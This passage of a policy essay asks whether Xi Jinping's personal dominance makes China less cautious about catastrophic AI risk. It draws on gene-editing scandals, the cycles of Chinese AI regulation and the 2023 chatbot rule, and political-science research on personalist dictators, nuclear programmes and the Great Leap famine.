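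These cases are therefore evidence about authoritarian secrecy more than about the concentration of power in one leader. Local officials hid bad news when the Politburo was a group of equals, so returning to that system would probably not stop them. The essay's deadliest example, the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, did happen under a dominant leader. It suggests that personal power mainly affects the size of a disaster, because a dominant leader can impose one mistake on the whole country.

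Drexel and Kelley's partial reply is that the media are far less free under Xi than they were when the Wenzhou trains collided. Chinese journalists and internet users helped expose several scandals under Hu, which would be harder today. But a collective leadership could have tightened censorship too.

Their list also leaves out dangers that Chinese officials caught in time and comparable failures in democracies. It can show how a cover-up works, but not how often one happens or how much more often it happens in China than in democracies.

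### The gene-edited babies

The case of He Jiankui, a scientist and entrepreneur at a university in Shenzhen, happened under Xi and involved a new technology. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls, the first people born from gene-edited embryos.

*Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes how He Jiankui's team used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to try to make children resistant to HIV. He Jiankui recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. The children stood to gain little, because doctors can already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm, which the team also did. Neither of the twins born from the experiment had the intended mutation, and the procedure caused unintended changes elsewhere in their genomes.

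Oversight was weak from the start. Guidelines from 2003 prohibited implanting a genetically modified embryo but had no legal force. The team forged its ethics approval. The rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, so the team had healthy people take blood tests in place of the couples.

The state had also encouraged He Jiankui. The central government chose him for its leading programme to attract scientific talent, public money helped build his companies, and state television showed him boasting about a gene-sequencing machine. When the news of the twins broke, the website of the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, published an article celebrating a historic breakthrough, then deleted it once worldwide condemnation began.

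The authorities acted only after foreign journalists exposed the experiment. He Jiankui hoped to publish in the journal Nature, which requires researchers to register clinical trials, so he registered his trial in a public Chinese registry on 8 November 2018. Reporters at MIT Technology Review found the entry and published the story on 25 November. The provincial government investigated, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Also in 2019, health officials drafted rules requiring national review of high-risk work such as embryo editing, and the leadership approved a national committee on the ethics of science and technology.

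Chen and colleagues doubt that these measures changed the underlying conditions, including the official desire for "world firsts". By 2023, He Jiankui was out of prison and proposing new gene-editing research related to Alzheimer's disease, according to the Taipei Times (2023).

A later case supports their doubts. In March 2025 a six-year-old girl died days after receiving an experimental gene-editing treatment for a rare developmental disorder, according to Caixin's *Fatal gene editing experiment tests China's clinical research oversight* (2026). Her condition was not life-threatening. Her parents had paid more than $800,000 towards the therapy, according to Retraction Watch's *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy* (2026), a joint investigation with the journal Science. The Shanghai researchers published a paper in Nature in February 2026 that did not mention her death.

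The hospital had used a provision that let it go ahead without approval from national regulators. After the girl died, it paid a modest fine to a local health authority, and the lead scientist faced no public penalty (CBS News, *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing*, 2026). So some local officials knew that something had gone wrong more than a year before the public did. The government investigated after the case became public and found that the researchers had failed to flag warning signs in primate tests, and that the hospital's ethics committee had approved the trial without enough safety evidence (The Straits Times, *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial*, 2026). In November 2026 the authorities fired the two lead researchers and barred them from government science projects for five years.

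Yet "amnesia" is too strong a word. Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, covered the death in depth in July, and state television broadcast the investigators' findings. Stricter rules limiting such trials to top hospitals had taken effect in May, two months before the exposure. China learns from its medical scandals, but slowly, and in both cases it needed outsiders to reveal what had happened.

Neither case shows that Xi's dominance causes recklessness. The pressure to achieve world firsts came from the top, but the oversight failures were local, and the 2019 remedy gave national regulators more control. The secrecy also extended beyond China. He Jiankui had told a number of scientists about his plans, most of them abroad, and none of them alerted the public. *He Jiankui's Genetic Misadventure, Part 2* (Nie and Pickering, 2018) rejects the idea that the affair proves China to be a wild land where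 bioethics hardly matters.

Outsiders may find an AI accident harder to expose than gene editing. Both gene-editing teams wanted to publish in a foreign journal, and that left evidence. An AI laboratory doesn't need to publish its failed safety tests. Anyone can examine an open-weight model after its release, but that reveals little about what happened while the company was building it.

### The argument since 2023

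Part of Drexel and Kelley's account, written six months after the release of ChatGPT, is now out of date. In their 2023 interview, they doubted that the few people in China warning about AI had much influence. A year later, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment described a significant shift in how Chinese AI circles viewed safety. Since then, well-connected experts have formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose leading figures include a former vice minister of foreign affairs and an adviser to the State Council. The Carnegie Endowment finds their claim to have government support credible, although their exact relationship with the government is unclear, as is their effect on policy.

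In *Promethean Rivalry*, Drexel acknowledged that China regulates AI but judged its "deficient safety culture" to be probably the greatest source of catastrophic AI risk. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, maintains that conclusion. He repeats that American companies pay much more attention to safety than Chinese ones, though he concedes that the American efforts are often for show. He also thinks the two governments could agree on limited controls in some areas, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. He describes Chinese laboratories as fast followers. Following may reduce the danger a little, because a follower can learn from the leader's accidents if it chooses to.

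Daniel Remler, also of CNAS, goes further in *Red Lines* (2026), describing Chinese AI regulation as an instrument of political control, not of safety in the Western sense. He takes the Party's eagerness to spread advanced AI as a sign that its controls are robust. Leaders that confident would feel little of the fear that Tegmark's argument relies on. Remler also reports that AI agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

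That figure is good evidence of weak safeguards at one company, but it does not connect them to Xi's personal power. A company short of money or chips might neglect safeguards under any leadership. Still, the CAC already requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, so it could demand better protection against malicious instructions if the leadership made that a priority.

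## The case that competition and the economy matter more than the leader

Both sides of the argument so far explain how cautious China is by who holds power, while *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) explains it by how strong China's leaders believe the country to be. The leaders loosen the rules when they think Chinese AI has fallen behind, so that companies can catch up, and tighten control again when they think it is doing well. The economy matters too, since a government can more easily accept harm to its own companies when growth is high.

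### Four periods since 2017

Singer and Sheehan call the years from 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era". After the State Council published its AI plan in 2017, provinces and cities competed to attract AI companies with research parks and subsidies. Chinese startups' share of the world's equity investment in AI jumped from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. China's economy grew at about 6.5% a year, and the government wrote hardly any rules for AI. China's leaders thought the country still had to catch up and saw AI mainly as a set of separate tools, such as facial and speech recognition.

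The "Crackdown Era" ran from early 2020 to late 2022. By then Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the Party believed China had largely caught up with the United States in important areas of AI, or even overtaken it. Economic growth fell to 2.3% in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and rebounded to 8.4% in 2021. The authorities stopped Ant's share sale, fined its affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in New York, and wrecked the private tutoring industry.

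In these years the CAC became the leading technology regulator and wrote two major AI rules. The first, in force from March 2022, covers the algorithms that choose what people see in news, video and shopping apps. Platforms responded by letting users turn off personalised recommendations. The second took effect in January 2023 and requires labels on deepfakes (realistic fake images, sound or video). Singer and Sheehan consider many provisions, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy", too vague to enforce.

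Several shocks then came close together. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and the release of ChatGPT a month later made Chinese leaders realize that their companies had fallen behind. The economy grew only 3.1% that year, and people protested against zero-COVID lockdowns. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and the government then temporarily stopped publishing the figure. During this "Catch-Up Era", the leadership put off a general AI law and began to check new regulations for their effect on business confidence. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, gained influence, while the CAC lost it.

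The "Crossroads Era" began in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, which Singer and Sheehan rank with the best American models of the time. They argue that technological confidence and economic growth now pull policy in opposite directions for the first time since 2017. Chinese AI looked strong, but venture capital investment in the country's AI startups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 from a year earlier. Early signs suggested more control. In March 2025 regulators adopted a rule requiring labels on AI-generated content. Officials in Zhejiang province reportedly screened investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers, and some DeepSeek employees reportedly surrendered their passports.

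Singer and Sheehan base their account on a single full cycle, which growth explains less well than technological confidence does. In the first period, the economy grew faster than in any later year except 2021, yet the rules were light. One reason may be that the technology was new and few governments had rules for it. Technological confidence fits all three completed periods better, but outsiders cannot observe it directly and may infer it partly from the policies they are trying to explain.

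### How scholars and companies softened the 2023 rule

The CAC's draft rule on generative AI, published in April 2023, shows the change of direction most clearly. It required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in training data and output, a standard that no developer could meet. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes. Technology companies lobbied more quietly, above all Baidu, which had released an invitation-only chatbot a month before the draft.

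The final version appeared in July. Angela Huyue Zhang compares the two texts in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and finds that the government weakened many of the strictest provisions.

| Subject | Draft of April 2023 | Final rule of July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal tools | No explicit exemption | Exempt if the public in China cannot use them |
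| Accuracy | Providers must ensure that output is true and accurate | Providers must take appropriate measures |
| Models that produce illegal content | Providers must adjust them within three months | No fixed deadline |
| Users who break the rules | Providers must suspend or end the service | Providers may instead warn users or limit some functions |
| Profiling of users | Forbidden | No specific ban |

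The final rule kept the CAC's security assessment for chatbots that could influence public opinion. But seven agencies signed it, and the planning commission was listed second, after the CAC. In Chinese government, the order of signatories indicates rank. Zhang concludes that officials who wanted to promote AI had gained more influence than those who wanted to control it. Zhang Linghan, a prominent Chinese legal scholar, made the case for promoting AI in an article titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

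Enforcement was also mild. Regulators approved 11 companies within two weeks of the rule taking effect in August 2023, and by the following April they had not investigated any of them for data violations, Angela Zhang told The Wire China. The CAC registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

So people outside the leadership could object to an AI rule under Xi and get it changed within three months. But they were arguing with a regulator, and asking for something a leadership worried about growth already wanted. The episode is weak evidence of what would happen to scholars who asked Xi to slow a project he favoured.

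### What the loosening shows about Xi's power

Xi's government relaxed its most important AI rule nine months after the Congress that gave him a third term. His power had not fallen in the meantime, so a loss of power cannot explain the change. China had also abolished the presidential term limit in the middle of the earlier period of light regulation. Between 2017 and 2023, Xi's position grew stronger while the rules went from loose to strict and then partly back, so his personal power alone cannot explain how cautious China is at a given moment.

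Concentrated power could still affect how cautious China is on average. A collective leadership might have tightened and loosened the rules at the same times, but started from stricter or looser ones. Xi also had to decide how to respond to ChatGPT and the slump, and another leader might have accepted slower growth to keep the original draft. Singer and Sheehan's history covers only one leader, so it can't be used to settle either point.

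The cycle is also mainly about political caution and the state's control over companies. Singer and Sheehan observe that the rules of the crackdown years dealt more with the flow of information than with safety. Caution about catastrophe seems to have followed a different timetable, as Chinese experts moved towards taking such risks seriously while the chatbot rules were loosening. By then, foreign debates about AI safety were influencing Chinese policy more, and China sent representatives to the first international AI safety summit, held in Britain in November 2023.

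### Why the swings are so abrupt

Concentrated power may explain the speed of these reversals better than their direction. *Agility Over Stability* (Zhang 2022) offers a theory of why Chinese regulation swings from very lax to very harsh. In this account, top leaders know little about any one industry, so they set broad priorities and leave the details to regulators. Because regulators' careers depend on their superiors, they avoid anything that might look like obstruction while the leadership is promoting an industry, and they have little reason to report problems. Companies lobby for leniency, and censorship suppresses public complaints. As a result, the leadership learns how bad the problems are only when a crisis threatens social stability.

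Then the leadership signals a change, and every agency acts at once to show its loyalty and to try to win jurisdiction from rival agencies. Courts do little to restrain them, and companies rarely resist.

Ant's case followed this course. China's central bank had been trying to tighten supervision of financial technology since 2018, but Ant kept growing rapidly. In July 2020 the company dropped "Financial" from its name, partly to avoid scrutiny, and then hurried towards a share sale that valued it at about $320 billion. On 2 November four regulators published draft rules on online lending, and the next day the authorities halted the sale. Zhang cites a Wall Street Journal report that Xi stopped it personally. About a week later came draft antitrust guidelines for online platforms, and agencies responsible for banking, data and education soon joined the campaign. A government reorganisation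 in 2018 had made such a campaign easier by giving one agency the antitrust powers that three had shared.

The crackdown cut the value of Chinese technology companies by more than $1 trillion, and regulators became timid again. In December 2023 the agency responsible for video games published a draft rule. Zhang said it did so partly to have an achievement to show by the end of the year. Share prices fell so sharply that other agencies had reason to hesitate before regulating anything.

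Before the crackdown began, DigiChina's *In China, Planning Towards AI Policy Paralysis* (2020) had described the timidity in this pattern. It reported that agencies were responding to tighter Party control with fear. When officials could not tell what the leadership wanted, doing nothing seemed safest.

It is harder to say how much of this comes from Xi. Zhang traces the volatile style back to the Party's years of guerrilla warfare under Mao, and writes only that centralisation under Xi "may have exacerbated the volatility". It plausibly did, because under a collective leadership officials had several patrons to watch, and an agency that thought a campaign had gone too far could look for one who agreed, whereas now all officials watch Xi. But Zhang's theory requires only a strong central leadership and weak courts, and China had both before 2012.

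For AI, the danger lies in the lax phase, when an accident could happen before regulation tightens. Zhang expects the leadership to respond decisively once a threat is clear, because a disaster would damage its standing. But by the time officials recognise a serious AI danger, it may be too late to reverse the harm. In The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang warns that the lenient approach to AI "could sow the seeds for a regulatory crisis tomorrow".

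### How officials and companies bend central policy

Even a clear signal from Xi does not always determine what the provinces do. In July 2025 he asked officials at a conference on cities whether every province should be developing AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, quotes the Party secretary of Guangxi, which plays a small part in Chinese AI, as saying the region "cannot be absent" from the field. Tan Tieniu, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned that duplicated projects could leave localities with bad debts.

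The duplication continued. National plans favoured specialised applications, but Fu found in November 2025 that companies were still releasing new language models with little commercial use. In 2026, according to Lawfare, cities were still competing to subsidise AI developers, and Beijing was offering vouchers for computing power.

Local officials were not quite disobeying the central government, because it was also promoting its "AI+" plan. They could choose which of the two messages to follow, and they mostly chose the one that brought investment. They have less to gain from strict supervision. Fu expects any attempt to strengthen regulation in the provinces to produce uneven results, as the treatment of DeepSeek suggests. Zhejiang's officials watched this one famous company very closely, while other local governments rushed to install its models.

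Central agencies also have competing priorities. At least 15 of them helped draft the 2017 AI plan, and the CAC's concern with political content often conflicts with the science and industry ministries' concern with growth. Companies exploit these differences, but at some risk. Didi listed in New York in 2021 against regulators' advice. The CAC then ordered app stores to remove Didi's app, and by the end of the year the company had announced that it would delist from New York.

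These cases support the view that competition drives much of Chinese AI policy, though that competition is among provinces, ministries and companies as well as with the United States. They also suggest that an order to speed up would be carried out more readily than an order to slow down, because more people would profit from it.

### Whether 2026 fits the cycle

The combination Singer and Sheehan described in 2025 has lasted. Chinese models remain strong, and high-tech manufacturing output rose 14.3% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026). The economy as a whole grew 4.6%, in line with the official target but well below the rates of 2017 or 2021. Retail sales of goods grew only 1.1%, a sign of weak domestic demand.

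Control has tightened in several areas. In April 2026 regulators ordered Meta to give up Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company it had bought for $2 billion four months earlier. According to War on the Rocks, Beijing had never before used its security review of foreign investment to undo a completed purchase. The same month, the CAC and four other agencies issued rules for AI companions, the first national rules of their kind in the world according to a University of Cologne blog. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports stricter enforcement, especially of the labelling rule. The government also wants to speed up AI legislation, according to China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that it has started work on a safety benchmark for large models.

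But regulators have not repeated the crackdown of 2020. In Sinica's *The Platform State*, a podcast recorded in mid-2026, Zhang and the economist Alex Yang say that regulators still treat generative AI lightly, and treat robots and other machines that act in the physical world differently. China's highest court makes a similar distinction. According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, people harmed by generative AI software must show that the provider was at fault, while the court applies a harsher standard to robots.

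The cycle predicts roughly this mixture when technology is strong and the economy is weak. But almost any mixture would fit, because strong technology predicts tighter rules and a weak economy predicts looser ones. A better test would come if growth recovered while Chinese models kept pace with American ones. If the rules stayed loose then, Singer and Sheehan's explanation would be hard to defend.

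The Manus decision also shows that tighter control does not necessarily mean more caution. It kept a valuable company out of American ownership but did nothing to make the company's AI safer.

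## Whether personalist rulers take greater risks

One leader's record cannot show what someone else would have done in his place, so political scientists compare many governments, including dictatorships with one another. They have mostly found that personalist dictators, whom nobody around them can restrain, start more conflicts, seek nuclear weapons more often and repress their people more than other dictators do. None of these studies is about AI, and hardly any of their data covers China under Xi.

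### Rulers whom colleagues can punish

In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the American political scientist Jessica Weeks examines when dictators have to worry about losing a war. Because other members of the elite can sometimes remove a dictator even though voters cannot, Weeks sorts dictatorships by whether those elites can punish the leader and by whether civilians or soldiers are in charge.

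| | Elites can punish the leader | Elites cannot punish the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians in charge | "Machine", such as the Soviet Union after Stalin | "Boss", such as Stalin |
| Soldiers in charge | "Junta", such as Argentina under its generals | "Strongman", such as Idi Amin in Uganda |

In a machine, the leader answers to civilian officials, who tend to be sceptical of using force. The officers in a junta can also punish their leader, but they are more willing to see force as a solution. A boss or a strongman faces no group that can punish him in this way, so he can survive a failure that would end another leader's career. Weeks adds that personalist systems tend to produce leaders who are already inclined to use force. Their advisers also have good reason to flatter them, because they owe their jobs to the ruler.

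Weeks tested this on military disputes from the second half of the twentieth century. Machines, which are dictatorships run by a civilian committee, were no more belligerent overall than democracies, while the other kinds of dictatorship started more conflicts. This suggests that a machine can be about as careful as an elected government. China was a machine under Hu, whose colleagues could outvote him, but Xi has moved it towards rule by a boss.

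Machines also sometimes take enormous risks. In 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev put nuclear missiles in Cuba and brought the world close to nuclear war. His colleagues removed him two years later, as Weeks's theory would predict, but the possibility of removal had not stopped him. Dangerous neighbours may also explain part of the pattern, because a country under threat may be more likely both to accept a strongman and to fight.

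### The pursuit of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to advanced AI than border disputes are, because they are a dangerous technology that a government must decide to develop. Earlier studies found that a country's political system made almost no difference to whether it sought them. Way and Weeks (2012) argue in *Making it Personal* that those studies missed the effect because they treated all dictatorships as one group when comparing them with democracies.

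The main explanation offered for why personalist rulers seek nuclear weapons is that they fear being overthrown. A strong army could deter invaders, but its generals might turn on the ruler. To guard against this, Saddam Hussein restricted communication among Iraq's senior officers so tightly that units could barely train together. Nuclear weapons are built by scientists rather than generals, so they offer protection from foreign enemies without making a coup easier.

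Personalist rulers also face fewer obstacles to building nuclear weapons. North Korea kept paying for its nuclear programme while its people starved. One estimate cited by Way and Weeks puts the programme's later cost at $700 million a year, nearly 2% of the economy. Sanctions may not deter a ruler who can live off the treasury and blame foreigners for the country's hardship.

Way and Weeks also suggest that many personalist rulers are narcissists who want nuclear weapons for prestige. This is the least convincing part of the explanation, because psychologists usually diagnose dictators from a distance, already knowing what those dictators did.

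The study covers 1946 to 2009. Way and Weeks measured personalism with eight questions about the leader's power, and used two lists of nuclear weapons programmes because historians disagree about when some programmes began. The following figures come from the January 2012 draft of their article, which they published in 2014.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of years spent pursuing nuclear weapons | 5.4–7% for personalist regimes, 2.1–2.7% for all others |
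| Odds of pursuing them in a given year, after adjusting for land borders and other factors | About 5 to 26 times as high for personalist regimes |
| Chance of starting a programme in a given year, with similar adjustments | About 2.4 to 3.2 times as high for personalist regimes |

The very large odds in the second row should be read with some caution. Each year of a programme adds to the count, and personalist regimes are often slow to finish. According to one of the lists, Libya sought a bomb for 33 years and never built one. The odds also fall by half or more in the versions that adjust for economic development. Way and Weeks attribute almost all of that drop to missing economic data, which removed the years after 2000, when Libya and North Korea were among the few countries still pursuing the bomb. A few governments therefore have a large influence on the result.

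The third row counts only the start of each programme, so slow progress cannot inflate its estimate. "About two to three times as likely" is the safer summary, but it is still a loose estimate because it rests on only 15 or 17 starts, depending on the list, and some versions are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The link between personalism and pursuit holds when Way and Weeks remove North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Libya, but they remove only one country at a time.

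Two of Way and Weeks's other checks are especially relevant to China. Dictatorships without a personalist ruler were not significantly more likely than democracies to pursue the bomb, so authoritarian rule alone does not account for the pattern. The link between personalist rule and pursuing the bomb also held when they compared each country only with itself at other times, which is close to the comparison needed for China. But this second check uses fewer than 800 of the roughly 7,500 yearly observations, because most countries never sought a bomb.

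### Personalisation and repression

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, measure personalism by degree instead of sorting rulers into types. They find that repression increases and respect for human rights declines as a dictator gathers power. Three of them had reported in 2018, in Good Authority's *Did Xi Jinping just become China's strongman*, that the same finding holds after accounting for international conflict and domestic dissent.

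Their explanation is that a ruling party gives a dictatorship ways to keep control besides force. The party can mobilise supporters, reward loyal citizens and withhold benefits from the rest. As one person takes over, these methods weaken and the ruler relies more on force.

This finding applies to China more easily than the others because it does not depend on whether Xi has become a fully personalist ruler. But the explanation for it only partly fits China. Xi has weakened his colleagues without dismantling the Party's organisation, which Good Authority describes as a pervasive network with a member in about one in four Chinese families. China therefore still has the means of control that supposedly make repression less necessary, yet it represses heavily. The finding also does not address caution about catastrophe, only caution in dealing with people.

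### How the datasets classify China

According to CNAS (2021), the standard data on types of dictatorship end in 2010, two years before Xi took power. Way and Weeks's nuclear data stop covering China much earlier, because they drop countries once they have the bomb and China tested its first in 1964. Their index counts Mao as personalist, so his bomb programme is part of the evidence that such rulers seek nuclear weapons, but the study has no information on how later Chinese leaders handled them.

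Researchers disagree about whether even Mao was a personalist ruler. The political scientist Barbara Geddes, whose research supplied much of the data, classifies regimes by their overall structure and treats Mao and Stalin as heads of single-party states. Way and Weeks use the same research but focus more on the leader's own power, so they count both men as personalist, though not Khrushchev or Jiang. Wright, in *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, avoids the choice by scoring party dominance, military rule and personalism separately. Xi's China would probably score high on both party dominance and personalism, which a single label would not show.

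When China abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, Good Authority judged that Xi had "not yet crossed the threshold into personalist dictatorship" but was getting closer. He largely controlled top appointments, but he had no security force loyal to him alone, as Vladimir Putin has in Russia's National Guard.

The case for calling Xi a personalist ruler is stronger now. Shirk wrote in 2018 that personalistic rule had returned, and Wen now calls China a personalist republic. The eight questions Way and Weeks used give a rough idea of what has changed and what remains uncertain.

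| Question | Xi's China in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Does high office depend on the leader's favour? | Largely yes |
| Does the leader choose most of the Politburo? | Very probably |
| Do specialists see the Politburo as a rubber stamp? | Some do, but outsiders cannot observe its meetings |
| Does the leader personally control the security forces? | Largely, through his Party and military posts |
| Has he upset the military hierarchy or created forces of his own? | Purges have emptied much of the high command, but he has no known private force |
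| Has he jailed, exiled or killed dissenting officers? | Courts have jailed senior officers for corruption, and it is unclear whether any of them dissented |
| Does the heir come from his family or ethnic group? | He has not named an heir |
| If he came from the army, has he sidelined its officers? | Does not apply, since Xi is a civilian |

Xi now looks clearly personalist on appointments and less clearly so on the armed forces. Good Authority hesitated to call him personalist in 2018 mainly because he rose through an established party, and such leaders usually find it harder to dominate their party than leaders who found their own. Yet a strong party restrains its leader only if its members can act together. *Can't coalesce, can't constrain* (2022) argues that power-sharing institutions are not enough, because each member is weaker than the ruler and internal conflict makes it hard for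 them to combine. The purges have presumably made it riskier for Xi's colleagues even to discuss opposing him. The Politburo's continued meetings are therefore weak evidence that it could stop him.

### How few regimes resemble China

Most of the personalist regimes behind these findings looked very different from China. Amin in Uganda, Saddam in Iraq and Rafael Trujillo in the Dominican Republic killed competent officials or replaced them with relatives and friends. In China, competence still matters for promotion, according to Good Authority, and the state has a large professional bureaucracy.

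The closest historical matches to present-day China are the Soviet Union under Stalin and China under Mao. Stalin dominated the Soviet state despite its highly developed bureaucracy, as Way and Weeks point out. Both rulers were willing to sacrifice enormous numbers of people for rapid industrial growth, which is a reason for concern. But two cases are too few for a statistical estimate, and both men came to power through revolution and civil war.

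Xi was never a rebel, which weakens the argument about how personalist systems select their leaders. Former rebels seem more likely than other leaders to seek nuclear weapons, perhaps because they distrust foreign allies and prize independence. Party elders chose Xi after he had spent decades working his way up through provincial posts, where a spectacular failure could have ended his career.

The lack of punishment is therefore the part of the theory that fits Xi best. It depends on the position he holds now, regardless of his temperament or how he rose to power.

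### Wanting a technology and handling it carelessly

A government can pursue a dangerous technology and still handle it carefully. Way and Weeks count weapons programmes, not accidents, so their results do not show whether personalist rulers run less safe laboratories. They expect such rulers to manage complicated projects badly, for the same reasons that these rulers' armies perform badly. Poor management could cause accidents as well as delays, but none of this research has measured whether it does. China's AI companies, which compete with the best in the world, also have little in common with Libya's failed bomb programme.

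The motive for seeking nuclear weapons may not apply to China's development of AI either. According to the Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics*, nuclear weapons matter less and less to the security planning of rich, militarily powerful countries, while some countries without advanced forces may find them more attractive. China already has a large army and nuclear weapons, so Xi does not need AI to deter an invasion the way Kim Jong Il, North Korea's ruler until 2011, needed a bomb.

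Strong countries have reasons to want powerful technology regardless of who governs them. Britain, France, Israel and India all started their nuclear weapons programmes as democracies. If AI appeals to great powers mainly because of rivalry and economic growth, personalist rule may add little to China's desire for it.

Fear of being overthrown could even make a ruler careful with AI. Tegmark argues that, unlike a bomb, an AI that escaped control would threaten the ruler himself. The motive Way and Weeks describe would then lead Xi to want AI for policing and weapons but avoid any system he believed his engineers could not control.

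The history of nuclear weapons gives some reason to doubt that a personalist ruler would recognise the danger, even to himself. Saddam Hussein wanted unconventional weapons partly to secure his rule. They brought years of sanctions, and the United States later gave his supposed stockpile as a main reason for the invasion that overthrew him.

Personalist rulers can also stop dangerous projects, as Muammar Gaddafi did when he gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme in 2003. The studies mostly count what rulers begin, so they provide less evidence about how readily a dominant leader abandons such a project.

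### Xi's boldness and restraint

Xi has often been bold. From 2013 China built artificial islands in disputed parts of the South China Sea and put military bases on them. In 2020 it imposed a national security law on Hong Kong despite the threat of American sanctions. The American government estimates that China's nuclear stockpile grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. McCahill (2020), in *The New Normal in Asia*, describes Xi as reversing the "reform and opening" policies behind China's 40 most prosperous years.

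Some of these choices may look safer to Xi than they do to outsiders. Shirk notes that the communist parties of the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe also replaced one-man rule with collective leadership, and later lost power. Xi is determined to avoid their fate, so he may see sharing power as the greater risk.

Xi has been more restrained about war. China last fought a full-scale war in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam under Deng, who had less personal control over the leadership than Xi has now. When Chinese and Indian troops fought in the Himalayas in June 2020, at least 24 soldiers died, but the two governments kept the fighting from spreading and later negotiated withdrawals. Xi has ordered large military exercises around Taiwan but has not attacked it.

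Xi has usually advanced abroad in steps too small to provoke a war. This fits Weeks's prediction only loosely. Personalist rulers would be expected to start more disputes, and Xi has started several, but he has not gambled as recklessly as Saddam did when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. A collective leadership might have taken many of the same steps, because China's claims in the South China Sea are much older than Xi's rule and its military was already growing quickly under Hu.

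If Xi treated AI as he treated the South China Sea, China would keep building slightly more capable systems and stop only when one seemed too dangerous. Gradual progress is safer when each step gives a clear warning before the next. Xi could watch how Washington responded to each move at sea and adjust, but an AI system might give no comparable signal before it caused serious harm.

Zero-COVID is the clearest case of Xi being more cautious than most other leaders about a danger to people's lives. For almost three years, until the policy ended suddenly in December 2022, he accepted severe restrictions and heavy economic losses to keep infections down. Xi could probably impose similar caution on AI if he came to fear it as much as he feared the virus.

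## Whether warnings reach the leader

Xi could impose zero-COVID because he knew about the virus and feared it. A leader can guard only against dangers he knows about, and dictators often learn of them late. Political scientists call this the dictator's information problem. Officials whose careers depend on the ruler tell him what he wants to hear. He cannot easily check their reports, because he has silenced the journalists, judges and protesters who might contradict them.

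Rulers know this and try to work around it. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, the political scientist Farrell (2023) describes governments that run opinion polls only officials can see and collect complaints through petition systems, so that they can learn what the public thinks without revealing it to the public.

One-man rule probably makes the problem worse. Under a collective leadership, an official who hid a failure from one leader had to worry that a rival would report it to another. Officials have less reason to worry about this when they all have to please the same leader. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents an economic model in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other, and subordinates who know better cannot stop a disastrous choice.

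### False harvests in the Great Leap Forward

The famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed tens of millions of people, is the worst known case. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) traces it partly to false reports. In early 1958 Mao attacked colleagues who had advised slower growth. He made Zhou Enlai, the premier, confess to excessive caution, and some provincial leaders lost their posts. Local officials then competed to announce implausibly large harvests. In June a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare. By September, officials in Guangdong claimed 30 times as much for rice.

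All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues give figures overstated their 1958 grain output, by between 13% (Jilin) and 308% (Shandong). Mao and other leaders began to worry about what to do with the surplus. In 1959 China planted grain on about 10% less land and exported 4.16 million tonnes, its highest figure in two decades.

To find out who knew about the famine, Fan and colleagues compared how much grain the central government required each province to send away with how much provincial officials sold back to hungry villages. Provincial officials were selling more back to the worst-hit areas by 1959 at the latest. The central government did not adjust its demands to the famine until 1961, after some 15 million people had died. Fan and colleagues conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine while the central government was largely unaware of it.

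But a government that knew and pressed on would have moved the grain in the same way. The historian Dikötter writes in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* that Mao received many reports of the horror and still demanded more grain. Zhou (2016) uses state archives in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* to argue that the Leap's failure was soon obvious and that officials deliberately ignored it. Some warnings probably reached Mao, among many more false reports of success that he preferred to believe. Fan and colleagues also think that wishful thinking kept him from discounting the inflated figures. Better reporting alone would not have been enough to correct such a leader's judgment.

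*The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) attributed officials' lies to ambition. It reported that provinces led by alternate members of the Central Committee, who could hope for full membership, took about 3% more grain than those led by full members. In an *Expression of Concern* (2023), the American Political Science Review said that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. The case for ambition therefore rests mainly on a later article, *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014), which compared officials ranked close to the line between alternate and full membership and again found a difference.

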